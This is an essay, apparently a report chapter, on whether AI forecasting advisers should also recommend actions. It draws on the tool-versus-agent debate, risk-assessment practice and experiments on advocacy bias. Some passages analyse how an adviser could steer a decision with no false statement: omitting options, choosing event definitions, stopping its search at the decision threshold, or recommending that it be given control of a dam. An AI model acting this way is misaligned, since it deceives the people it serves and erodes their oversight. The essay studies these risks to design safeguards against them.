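The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, tried to fill the gap Leicht identified with a competition launched in February 2026. Its forecasters supplied probabilities for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and effects on the workforce. Entrants used a four-page template to tell a named political leader what the options were and which to choose. The 29 entries included advice on India's exposure to a crash in AI chip stocks and on British doctrine for autonomous weapons. The organiser reasoned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and that most work on AI safety stops at drawing attention to a problem. Handing over finished advice skips several stages at which an idea could stall.

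This is a good argument for having somebody turn forecasts into recommendations, but not for having the forecaster do it. In the competition, the people who wrote the recommendations had not made the forecasts. The judges' grades also do not show whether a minister would act on the papers. And the organiser describes policy as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change that, which leaves out the values that divided the two hydrologists.

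### The dispute over tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should inform people and leave them to act. He thought the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI, had neglected this possibility. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

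Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step, calculating which action would do most to maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action and its likely effects, whereas an agent carries out the action. So Karnofsky's tool already recommends. He thought this was safe because the program has no goal that depends on what the user does next. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that understating the traffic on a route would serve. If that held for every AI adviser, motivated forecasts would not arise and there would be little reason to forbid recommendations. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether it holds for language models.

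In an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky first sketched a pure conditional forecaster, a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Five days later he sent a longer version that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants and reports the action that scores highest. Tallinn had already pointed out that someone could easily attach a simple "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. A developer who sells a forecast-only model therefore cannot stop its customers from turning it into a recommender. But the customer writes the part that scores the outcomes, so the recommendation reflects the customer's values and not the model's.

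The best-known reply to Karnofsky is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will displace tools for two reasons.

The first argument is economic. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, players once won games by choosing well among the moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

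Speed is a reason to let an AI recommend actions, but it is also a reason to let the AI act without approval. If an AI takes five minutes to produce forecasts and officials need another 55 to choose an action, the response takes 60 minutes. If officials instead need 15 minutes to approve a recommendation, it takes 20. If the AI acts on its own, it takes five. These differences matter little for a river that rises over several days, but even 20 minutes may be too long when defending against a cyberattack.

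The case for letting an AI adviser recommend actions is strongest where everyone accepts a single goal. Chess and high-frequency trading, another of Gwern's examples, also have such a goal. A chess player who overrules a better program is making a worse move, whereas a mayor may overrule a better forecaster because she weighs the residents' safety differently.

Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to do. Most of his examples are choices inside the machine, such as which data to learn from or how long to compute. A forecast-only system can make all of these choices, deciding which news reports about the river to read and how long to analyze them, and still give the town only a probability. But it might learn more from an experiment in the outside world, such as having the town open a sluice for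 an hour. Karnofsky answered that a tool can suggest such a test and explain why. The tool would then be recommending what to measure, but not whether to evacuate.

The economic prediction looks partly right so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But agents have not replaced systems that only forecast, such as Bridgewater's and FutureSearch's, so some users evidently want a probability and prefer to decide for themselves.

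Recommending actions carries a risk that forecasting alone does not. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, one of the most useful resources available is the AI itself. Asked how to protect the valley, a capable system might recommend that the town give it control of the dam. The advice could be sincere and even correct, but the town would be relying on the system's forecast of its own performance. A system that could only answer questions about floods would never have suggested this.

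### Choosing which options to show

The main answer to Kendall and his successors is that conditional forecasts give decision makers most of what they ask for. Once the town can work out the expected total cost of each action, it can see that sandbags are cheapest. Recommending sandbags would then add nothing unless the adviser's values differed from the town's, in which case the town should know what those values are. Unlike absolute forecasts, conditional ones also don't require the adviser to guess what the town will do.

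But the table has only three options because somebody left out the rest. If the town can choose whether to sandbag each of 12 stretches of riverbank, and can evacuate nobody, the east bank or everyone, it has 12,288 possible plans. At $8 each, which is what FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost, an AI system could forecast the results of every plan for about $98,000, but no mayor could read all the forecasts. Someone has to choose the five or six plans worth showing, and that choice is already a kind of recommendation.

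Leaving out an option can do as much damage as a lie. Suppose an adviser who wants the town to do nothing reports the risks of staying and of evacuating, but never mentions sandbags. Staying looks cheaper, at 0.8 million against 1 million, so the town stays. On average it is 200,000 worse off than if it had laid sandbags, the same loss that the false report of 12% caused. Both forecasts are true, so the omission doesn't hurt the adviser's Brier score or show up in a calibration check. A score for accuracy therefore can't discourage the omission, but paying the adviser according to how the town fares might.

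Forbidding recommendations does not keep an adviser's preferences out of the decision, because the adviser still chooses which forecasts to report. If anything, an adviser who openly recommends doing nothing gives a mayor a reason to ask about the alternatives, whereas a short list of honest forecasts looks neutral even if those preferences shaped it.

But the choice of options does not have to reflect the adviser's preferences. In Karnofsky's longer program, the user's goals determine which action ranks highest. The town could likewise state its costs in advance and have the system show the plans that score best on them. If councillors disagree about whether to count the danger to residents as 10 million or 15 million, the system can show the best plan for each figure. The system would still be selecting plans, but anyone with the town's figures could repeat the selection.

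It works less well when there are too many plans to check. Including the timing of each step and the dam's releases would turn the 12,288 plans into millions, so the system would have to choose which ones to examine. A preference could influence that choice without leaving any trace in the answer. The simplest safeguard is to let residents, the bus company or a rival AI system add plans to the list. The forecaster would have to estimate the results of these plans alongside the others, for a few dollars each. But this helps only if someone else knows the valley well enough to think of options such as sandbags, and towns often consult an expert because nobody else has that knowledge.

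## The case for doing both in separate steps

A town may need its hydrologist to suggest sandbags, but it also needs to know that the hydrologist did not choose the 8% forecast to make sandbags seem worthwhile. The middle position tries to meet both needs by letting one organisation or AI system forecast and recommend, as long as it finalises the forecast before recommending anything and whoever produces the forecast does not answer to whoever makes the recommendation.

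Suppose the adviser records a forecast of 8% on Monday morning, with reasons, and the mayor doesn't ask what to do until the afternoon. If the adviser then recommends evacuating, the adviser has to defend the values behind that advice. Raising the forecast to 12% to justify it would leave both numbers on the record, and the adviser would have to explain the change.

Fixing the order is not enough. An adviser who already wants an evacuation on Monday morning, and knows the mayor's question is coming, can record 12% from the start. The second condition is meant to prevent this. For AI, it might mean using separate models for the two steps.

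### Risk assessment and risk management

The best-known version of this position comes from the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after disputes over how federal agencies handled substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates a hazard's effects on people's health from the available facts, from *risk management*, which weighs possible regulations and chooses one.

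Some critics of the agencies wanted to move risk assessment into an outside organisation, much as Kent had wanted for intelligence. The committee rejected this because assessors need to know which regulations an agency is considering to estimate people's exposure under each, and new options can appear while the agency deliberates. It also compared how four agencies organised the work and found no clear evidence that policy had less influence on assessments where assessors and policy staff were more separate. The committee acknowledged that the agencies differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against separating the staffs.

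So the committee proposed leaving the staff where they were and separating the science from the policy choices in concept and in writing. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency would publish a written assessment that distinguished the science from any policy choices in it. Independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced its plans, since an agency that has announced a regulation has in practice already decided. The reviewers could not work for the agency or have taken a public position on the substance's risks. Decisions not to regulate would go through the same review. The town would need that last rule too, because a panel that reviewed only decisions to evacuate would never see a forecast that an adviser had lowered to prevent an evacuation.

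The committee did not believe that assessment could be entirely free of policy. When data are missing, assessors have to choose a method for filling the gap, such as a mathematical curve for estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee wanted agencies to make these choices in advance, in what it called inference guidelines. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains that without such guidelines, the choice falls to individual assessors, or to managers who may already favor or oppose regulation in that case.

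Suppose the last 30 years of river records give a 12% chance of a flood and the last 100 years give 8%. Experts could defend either, and a hydrologist who wants an evacuation will probably find the recent records more persuasive. If the town adopted a guideline two years ago to use the 100-year record, nobody chose that record for its effect on this week's decision. A hydrologist could still depart from the guideline for a scientific reason, such as a new dam that makes the old records irrelevant, but would have to write the reason down. For an AI forecaster, the guideline could specify the instructions, the data sources and the number of runs to average, which would also stop an official from running the forecast ten times and keeping the highest answer.

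The council's sequel, *Science and Decisions* (2009), kept the 1983 concepts within a broader framework, in which agencies design an assessment around the decision it will inform. A later National Academies report that draws on this framework recommends spending more effort on an estimate when the options could have very different effects on public health, or when those effects are highly uncertain. In the valley, knowing whether the risk is 9% or 11% is very useful, while knowing whether it is 2% or 4% is almost useless. But forecasters who know this much about the decision also know which answer would favour which action. The 2009 design therefore makes forecasts more useful but also makes it easier for forecasters' preferences to influence them, so the written record and the outside review become more important.

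### The Federal Reserve and the climate panel

Federal Reserve staff have for decades presented their economic forecast separately from the policy options. Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, they sent its members the forecast, known as the Greenbook. Usually one day later they sent the options in the Bluebook, which dates from 1965 and came to be called "Monetary Policy Alternatives". In June 2010 the two became Books A and B of a single report, the Tealbook. The Federal Reserve's *September 2010 Tealbook Book A Tables and Charts* (2010) lists the files for the meeting of 21 September 2010, with those on the outlook and its risks dated 15 September and those on strategies and alternatives dated 16 September.

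This arrangement puts the two steps in separate documents, but the Board's staff prepare both. It also cannot put the forecast entirely before the decision, because the factors behind the staff's main forecast include a charted path to 2012 for the federal funds rate, which the committee is about to set. The staff have the same difficulty as the adviser who has to guess whether the town will lay sandbags.

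The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Thousands of volunteers in three working groups write its reports about every six years (Pearce and Mahony, 2023). The first group covers the physical science, the second covers the impacts of climate change and ways to adapt, and the third covers options for limiting climate change. One group therefore estimates warming and a different group compares ways to cut emissions, each in its own report.

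But government representatives approve both the outlines and the final content. In the valley, this would mean the mayor signs off on the hydrologist's report before anyone else reads it. Many governments with conflicting interests may keep one another from distorting the science much, but a town's single mayor would have no such check.

An AI adviser could solve one problem that these bodies have to accept. Suppose the adviser recommends evacuation on Monday, and on Tuesday a councillor suggests sandbags. A human hydrologist would have to estimate how well sandbags work after publicly backing evacuation. With an AI system, the town can ask a fresh copy that has never seen the recommendation. The copy has no earlier advice to defend, although it will share any preference that training gave the first copy.

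### Can a forecaster avoid value judgments?

All these arrangements work best if the forecaster can finish the first step without judging how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this is impossible. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

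Rudner's argument clearly applies to a hydrologist who can say only "it will flood" or "it won't". She has to choose how probable a flood must be before she says "it will flood". If she wants her answer to serve the town, she will choose the town's 10% threshold, and so make the mayor's decision.

This doesn't justify letting forecasters' wishes shape their forecasts. Elliott (2011) notes that Rudner and C. West Churchman, who made a similar argument, thought it wrong to accept a hypothesis merely because it suits one's values. They thought values could only help decide how much evidence to require. The hydrologist may insist on a second gauge reading because people could drown, but wanting them to leave doesn't justify reading the gauge too high.

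Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson from Rudner's argument. Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and just report how probable they are. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine, so no single probability is the correct threshold for accepting it.

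The same problem arises in the valley as soon as a second person uses the forecast. Suppose a farmer should move his cattle if the chance of a flood is above 2%. "It won't flood" would lead the mayor to the right action but the farmer to the wrong one. A forecast of "8%" lets both choose correctly, and the hydrologist doesn't need to know that the farmer exists. This is a good description of what a forecast-only adviser does, though Jeffrey did not offer it as a fully satisfactory account of science.

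### When the probability has to be a word

Jeffrey's solution depends on scientists being able to report the probability they believe. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but revives his conclusion with a more general argument about how advisers have to communicate. They have to express their beliefs in whatever form their audience uses, and the beliefs may not fit that form exactly.

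US intelligence analysts have this problem with Directive 203, under which ODNI requires them to state likelihoods using a fixed set of terms, each with a range of probabilities. "Roughly even chance" covers 45% to 55% and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. An analyst who puts an event at 54% must therefore call it a "roughly even chance", while one who puts it at 56% must call it "likely". Either term fits at exactly 55%.

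Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of an attack across a border is about 55%, but gets anything from 52% to 58% depending on how she weighs the evidence. She has to report this as either "roughly even chance" or "likely." If the minister takes each term to mean the middle of its range, the first means 50% and the second 67.5%, so a minister who sends troops when the chance is above 60% will send them only if she writes "likely." The analyst can't tell from the evidence which term is correct, so she has to consider whether it would be worse to send troops for nothing or to leave the border unguarded, which is for the minister to decide.

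Trying to mislead the minister as little as possible doesn't settle the question either. If the analyst believes the probability is 56%, the required term, "likely", leaves the minister's estimate 11.5 points too high. "Roughly even chance" would leave it only 6 points too low, but she isn't allowed to use that term. The agencies could adopt a rule for close cases, such as always using the lower term. This would stop analysts from choosing the term that suits a policy, but it would make every borderline threat sound less probable, and choosing such a rule requires a value judgment about which error is worse.

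In the valley, the adviser would gain nothing by changing 8% to 12% if it had to use the same vocabulary, because both are "very unlikely", a term that covers 5% to 20%. But the town could not apply its 10% rule. If it used the middle of the range, 12.5%, it would evacuate on an honest forecast of 8%.

Reporting numbers removes most of this problem. An analyst torn between 54% and 56% can report either, and the minister will hear a difference of two points instead of 17.5. A small change in the forecast can still change the action, but the minister now sets the threshold where that happens, and the minister is the one who should weigh the errors. AI forecasters already give numbers and should keep doing so, even where human analysts have to use words.

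### Uncertainty about the number

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He argued that to report a probability of 8% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, which still requires a value judgment. The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000. *Values in Science* presents it as a challenge to the ideal of value-free science itself, not just a complaint that scientists fall short of it.

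Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Scientists had to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one without. If they wrongly found dioxins dangerous, regulators would shut down useful industries, and if they wrongly found them safe, the public would stay exposed. In her view, stating the uncertainty doesn't remove the problem, because scientists still have to decide that the statement is accurate enough.

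*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) replies that scientists can always weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can give a range, show how the answer changes with the model, say "if you accept these assumptions, then this follows", or, in the extreme, say that they don't know. Betz thinks such statements can be as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, and that elected officials should then decide how cautious to be. He holds up as an example the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. Authors give a full probability distribution only if they can support one. Otherwise they give a single probability, a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change, and if they know less than that, they describe how little they know.

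Betz shows that scientists can avoid the value judgment, but the resulting forecast may be too vague to use. A hydrologist might be sure that the chance of a flood is between 3% and 20%. The town's threshold is inside that range, so somebody still has to choose a number, and the mayor knows less about rivers than the hydrologist. Betz accepts that value-free advice might sometimes lead to worse decisions and wants more research on this, but notes that critics have offered little detailed evidence of it. Most philosophers who work on the question now reject the value-free ideal and debate how scientists should handle values. Some still defend it, including Menon and Stegenga (2023), who argue in *Sisyphean science* that value freedom is worth pursuing.

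Much of Douglas's objection has a practical answer, though, when the adviser can give a probability. Suppose the hydrologist thinks the flood risk is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, depending on how much snow has melted upstream. The overall probability is 8%, and the town needs only that figure if it has to choose today between staying and evacuating. The uncertainty matters only if the town can wait. If a reading tomorrow will show which figure is right, the town can stay if the risk is 4%, with an expected loss of 0.4 million, and evacuate if it is 12%, at a cost of 1 million. The average is 0.7 million, compared with 0.8 million for deciding today to stay, so the reading is worth up to 100,000. The hydrologist can report what the reading might show and let the town decide whether to pay for it, without having to judge whether 8% is accurate enough.

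This extra information is more necessary when the forecaster is an AI, because an AI can output "8%" whether the figure is based on a century of river records or is largely a guess.

### The choices that remain

Even a forecaster who gives exact probabilities has to choose, or let someone else choose, which events to forecast and how to define them. A town that gets only a river forecast learns nothing about the risk of a landslide. Suppose there is a 20% chance that water gets into some cellars, an 8% chance that it tops the embankment and a 2% chance that it stands a metre deep in the streets. Each is an honest answer to "How likely is a flood?", but the town's 10% threshold is based on a loss of 10 million, which happens only if water tops the embankment. An adviser who wants an evacuation can report the 20% without lying, and will score well for accuracy if the forecast includes the definition.

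It is harder to see how much the adviser can achieve by choosing when to stop searching. Suppose an adviser believes 8%, wants an evacuation and never misreports. It reads reports from upstream one at a time, each of which moves its estimate slightly, and stops as soon as the estimate reaches the town's threshold of 10%. If that never happens, it reads on until the evidence rules out a flood. A forecaster who updates correctly can't expect its estimate to rise or fall on average, so if *q* is the chance of stopping at 10%,

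$$q \times 10\% + (1-q) \times 0\% = 8\%,$$

which makes *q* 80%. If the town evacuates at 10%, the adviser gets its way four times out of five, without telling a lie. Its forecasts are even calibrated, since a flood follows 10% of those that say 10%.

The town spends 800,000 on average, the same as its expected loss if it had relied on the initial 8% estimate and stayed. The adviser's search has therefore left it no better or worse off. If the adviser had read every report, and the reports had settled the matter in time, the town would have evacuated only in the 8% of cases with a real flood, at an average cost of 80,000. An AI system that decides for itself when it has read enough could deprive the town of this saving without stating anything false in its answer.

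All of these choices involve values, but the forecaster doesn't have to make them. Before the search starts, the council can list the risks it wants forecast, define a flood as water over the embankment, and set a deadline or a fixed number of reports to read. The council then settles the question before its members know which answer it will favour, just as the Red Book's guidelines settle the method in advance. Sometimes an important report will arrive just after the deadline. The forecaster should then be free to reopen the forecast, as long as the old number stays on the record with the reason for the change.

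## Does arguing for an action bend people's estimates?

The case for restricting advisers depends on the claim that people who argue for an action come to estimate the facts in its favour, a tendency called *advocacy bias*. The evidence so far has been cases like Sihanoukville, where the CIA's economists may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to advocacy. Experiments can provide better evidence.

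Suppose a hydrologist recommends evacuating a valley and also gives a high flood risk. Arguing for the evacuation may have changed what she believes about the river, a bus company that would profit from the evacuation may be paying her, or the town may have picked her because she was already alarmed. Forbidding her to make recommendations would help only if arguing had changed her belief. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to argue for or against an action, so that both groups hold the same opinions on average beforehand.

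### One lawsuit, read from two sides

The best-known experiments use a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. A real judge read the papers and set the award at $30,560, which the participants don't know. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) describes a 1993 version in which researchers randomly assigned 160 students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read identical facts and guessed the judge's award, with a small payment for accuracy. On average, each side erred in its own favour, with plaintiffs guessing $38,953 and defendants $24,426.

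In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer varied when participants learned which side they represented. Some learned it before reading 27 pages of testimony, and others only after reading the testimony and guessing the judge's award. Autor explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay, and the judge's award applied if they failed to agree.

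The pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the judge and settled less often. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing the role first widened the gap between the two guesses by 0.93 standard deviations, in a sample of 94. That is a large effect. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers ordinarily vary.)

The effect shrank when other researchers repeated the experiment. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role while reading, but the difference was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favored there being no effect. They still call the replication successful because the results point in the same direction, which seems generous for the claim about settlements. For the guesses, the replication found an effect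 of 0.39 standard deviations, which is probably closer to the truth than the original 0.93.

Assigning roles by lot rules out self-selection, but pay could still have affected people's estimates. In the 1995 experiment, every $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 to the participants, and if a pair could not agree, the judge's award determined what they took home. A plaintiff therefore had a financial reason to hope for a high award, apart from having to argue for one.

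The timing still matters for the proposal to forecast first and recommend later. Someone who guesses the award before learning which side she is on can't bias the guess toward that side. But a hydrologist who has watched the river for weeks probably favours an action before she records any forecast, so forecasting first may not prevent the bias.

### Debaters who get their side by lot

Debating tournaments come closer to isolating the effect of arguing, because debaters' rewards don't depend on whether their claims are true. The organisers announce a motion, assign debaters at random to propose or oppose it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They surveyed the debaters just before they spoke and again after the hour-long debate.

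One set of questions asked debaters how likely it was that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, did the UK more harm than good. Another question asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so debaters could not justify a high answer by citing their own skill. The researchers rewarded accuracy using a version of the Brier score, so an honest answer gave the best chance of a prize.

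Before the debaters knew the motion or their side, those later assigned to opposite sides gave the same answers about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated the answer that helped their side 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did. On questions about the debates in other rooms, the gap was 5.9 points. Debaters whose politics matched the motion differed from the others by 4.6 points on the facts, so the assigned side shifted estimates at least as much as politics did.

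Hearing the other side's best arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap. The gap on facts narrowed to 5.1 points and the gap on other rooms widened to 7.9, but chance could explain either change. About 80% of the post-debate gap on facts remained the next day.

Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then didn't allow for having searched unevenly. This imbalance accounts for about 14% of the effect on facts and 44% of the effect on the other rooms. The hydrologist who spends Monday drafting the case for evacuation may make the same mistake if she notices how many reasons she has but forgets that she was looking for them.

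The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion. Before the debate, the two sides divided the money in nearly the same way, though this was the most complicated item in the survey and online participants may have rushed it. If the result is right, preparing an argument changed what debaters believed more than what they wanted. That would be evidence against expecting an adviser's facts to stay fixed while only the recommendation reflects a preference.

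#### How large is the effect?

The gaps amount to about a quarter of a standard deviation, less than a third of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. The researchers suspect the laboratory gaps were larger because those studies used unusually divisive issues and journals preferred large results.

Even the smaller figure could matter for the valley. People on opposite sides differed by 7.2 points, so each side moved by about 3.6 points. An adviser who believes 8% and moves that far would report 11.6%, and the town would evacuate. But the debaters' answers were mostly near 50%, where a given proportional change in the odds moves a probability furthest. The same change would raise 8% to only about 9.1%, and the town would stay. The debaters weren't asked about rare events, so we can't tell from their answers which calculation is right.

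The debaters were also guessing about things they barely knew. They had about a 65% chance of winning the prize for accuracy, and the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, had a 69% chance. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which would have given them a 75% chance. A hydrologist reading a gauge has better evidence, and so less room to bias an estimate toward a preferred action.

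Raising the prize from 5 euros to 50 made no detectable difference to the bias on facts, but the estimate is so imprecise that the larger prize could have removed 70% of the gap or nearly doubled it. On the other rooms, the gap was about 9 points with the smaller prize and 5 with the larger, a difference that chance could also explain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that paying for accuracy is useless.

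Experience had mixed effects. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap on facts of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased about the other rooms. But *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), an older experiment, found overoptimism about the outcome only among people assigned a role in which they had long experience. The results may differ because experienced debaters have spent years arguing both sides, while most professionals have spent their careers on one.

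### Experts retained by one side

Expert witnesses are a better model for an adviser than partisan debaters, because witnesses are supposed to give the same opinion whoever hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and Rufino paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender with two standard instruments, a checklist of psychopathic traits and a tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

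Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was clearer on the psychopathy checklist, which leaves more to the expert's judgment. This supports the Red Book's idea of settling the method in advance, since an expert who follows a fixed procedure has fewer opportunities to favour one side.

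UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that in most pairs of opposing experts, the scores differed by more than chance would explain, but some experts showed no bias. It is also unclear from the experiment how much of the bias came from feeling part of a team and how much from money. The researchers assigned the experts to sides, but an expert who believed a prosecutor was paying may have hoped for more work from that prosecutor.

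Later attempts to produce the same bias have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in legal psychology a summary of a child abuse case. They told each participant that they were working for the defence, a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it.

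More than half of these participants were students, and the researchers had to lower their target from 206 people to 158, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier attempts to produce the bias by sending participants letters from one side or the other. Sauerland and colleagues succeeded, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not. Advocacy bias is therefore common but not automatic, and a mild hint about who is paying may not be enough to cause it.

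A slant in the evidence people present would be easy to miss in practice. A hydrologist who favours evacuation could report an honest estimate of 8%, then list five warning signs and only one reassuring one. Her Brier score would be as good as her knowledge allowed, but the mayor would still come away more frightened than an 8% risk warrants.

### Experts who choose their side

Outside experiments, experts and clients choose each other rather than being paired at random. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant in a death penalty case, and for whom. About two-thirds would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and a fifth would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and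 none would work only for the prosecution.

Experts who would reject only the prosecution opposed the death penalty most strongly. Their average support was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for either side and 2.7 among those who refused all such cases. So the experts willing to work for either side support the death penalty more than those who stay out, while the defence can also draw on a small group who already share its view. The survey recorded what experts said in 2010 they would do, not what they estimated in a case, but it shows how a group of advisers can be slanted before any of them argues for an action.

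Selection of this kind also makes institutions harder to compare. An agency that forbids recommendations will probably attract people who never much wanted to make them. If its forecasts are less biased than a lobby's, the reason may be the rule, or it may be that the agency hired different people. If hiring explains the difference, imposing the rule on the lobby would do little to reduce bias in its forecasts.

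### When money depends on the advice

Paid advocates are overoptimistic. Chao and colleagues describe a survey that asked 481 American litigators to name the minimum result that would count as a win in a pending case, and the probability of achieving it. The median estimate was 70%, but 56% of the litigators achieved their minimum result. This gap has several causes, because lawyers choose their cases, earn money from them and spend months arguing them. It may also partly reflect the overconfidence people show when they have nothing to argue.

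Two of the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues review better isolate the effect of pay. In one, from 2017, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to buy it for themselves, which someone who was only lying to clients would not do. Outside the laboratory, financial advisers also put their own savings into the underperforming funds that pay them sales commissions.

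In the other study, Gneezy and colleagues varied whether 900 online workers examined the investments before or after learning which one paid a commission. The share who believed the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. Nobody paid the workers for the accuracy of this answer, so some may have been justifying themselves rather than reporting what they believed. Even so, the result is good support for having an adviser write down an estimate before learning which answer pays.

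#### Stock analysts who distort in two directions

Paid advisers who give both a forecast and a recommendation don't always bend them the same way. Stock analysts, for example, forecast a company's earnings and also recommend buying, holding or selling its shares. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared the two to distinguish analysts who are sincerely too optimistic from those who distort on purpose. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both. An analyst who distorts on purpose has reason to pair a glowing recommendation, which brings in small investors, with a modest earnings forecast, which pleases the company's managers because they like to beat it.

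Malmendier and Shanthikumar found the second pattern often, and more often where the analysts' employers had conflicts of interest. These analysts biased their recommendations but kept their earnings forecasts realistic or even too low. Letting them recommend may therefore have done less harm than one would fear to readers who used only the forecasts, but it did a lot of harm to small investors who followed the recommendations.

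This also limits what a town can learn by checking whether the adviser's forecast and recommendation agree. "8%, and evacuate" may reflect an honest disagreement about values, as suggested earlier, but it could also come from a hydrologist who gives an accurate number to protect her forecasting record and recommends evacuation to benefit the bus company.

#### Fed officials without a vote

At the Federal Reserve, people with less influence over the decision apparently bent their forecasts more. The presidents of its regional banks all attend meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates and submit forecasts, but most of them take turns voting. In *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC* (2011), Tillmann compared the inflation forecasts of voters and non-voters. Non-voters who favoured higher interest rates predicted more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured lower rates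 predicted less. Tillmann concludes that non-voters use their forecasts to influence the other members.

Anyone who sincerely expects high inflation will want higher rates, but this applies to voters and non-voters alike, so it doesn't explain why the two groups differ. The result is consistent with the worry that an adviser who may not recommend actions can influence the decision only by slanting the estimate. It doesn't directly test a ban on recommendations, though, because non-voting members can still argue for a policy at the meeting, even though they can't vote on it.

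#### Budgets with a threshold

Governments that forecast their own finances have an obvious reason to be optimistic. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the bias was larger during booms and larger three years ahead than one. Forecasts were even more optimistic in countries bound by the euro area's deficit limits. A government that has to keep its deficit under a ceiling can cut spending or predict more growth, and predicting more growth is easier. The town's 10% rule would put the same pressure on any hydrologist who cares how the decision turns out.

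### Correcting the bias within one adviser

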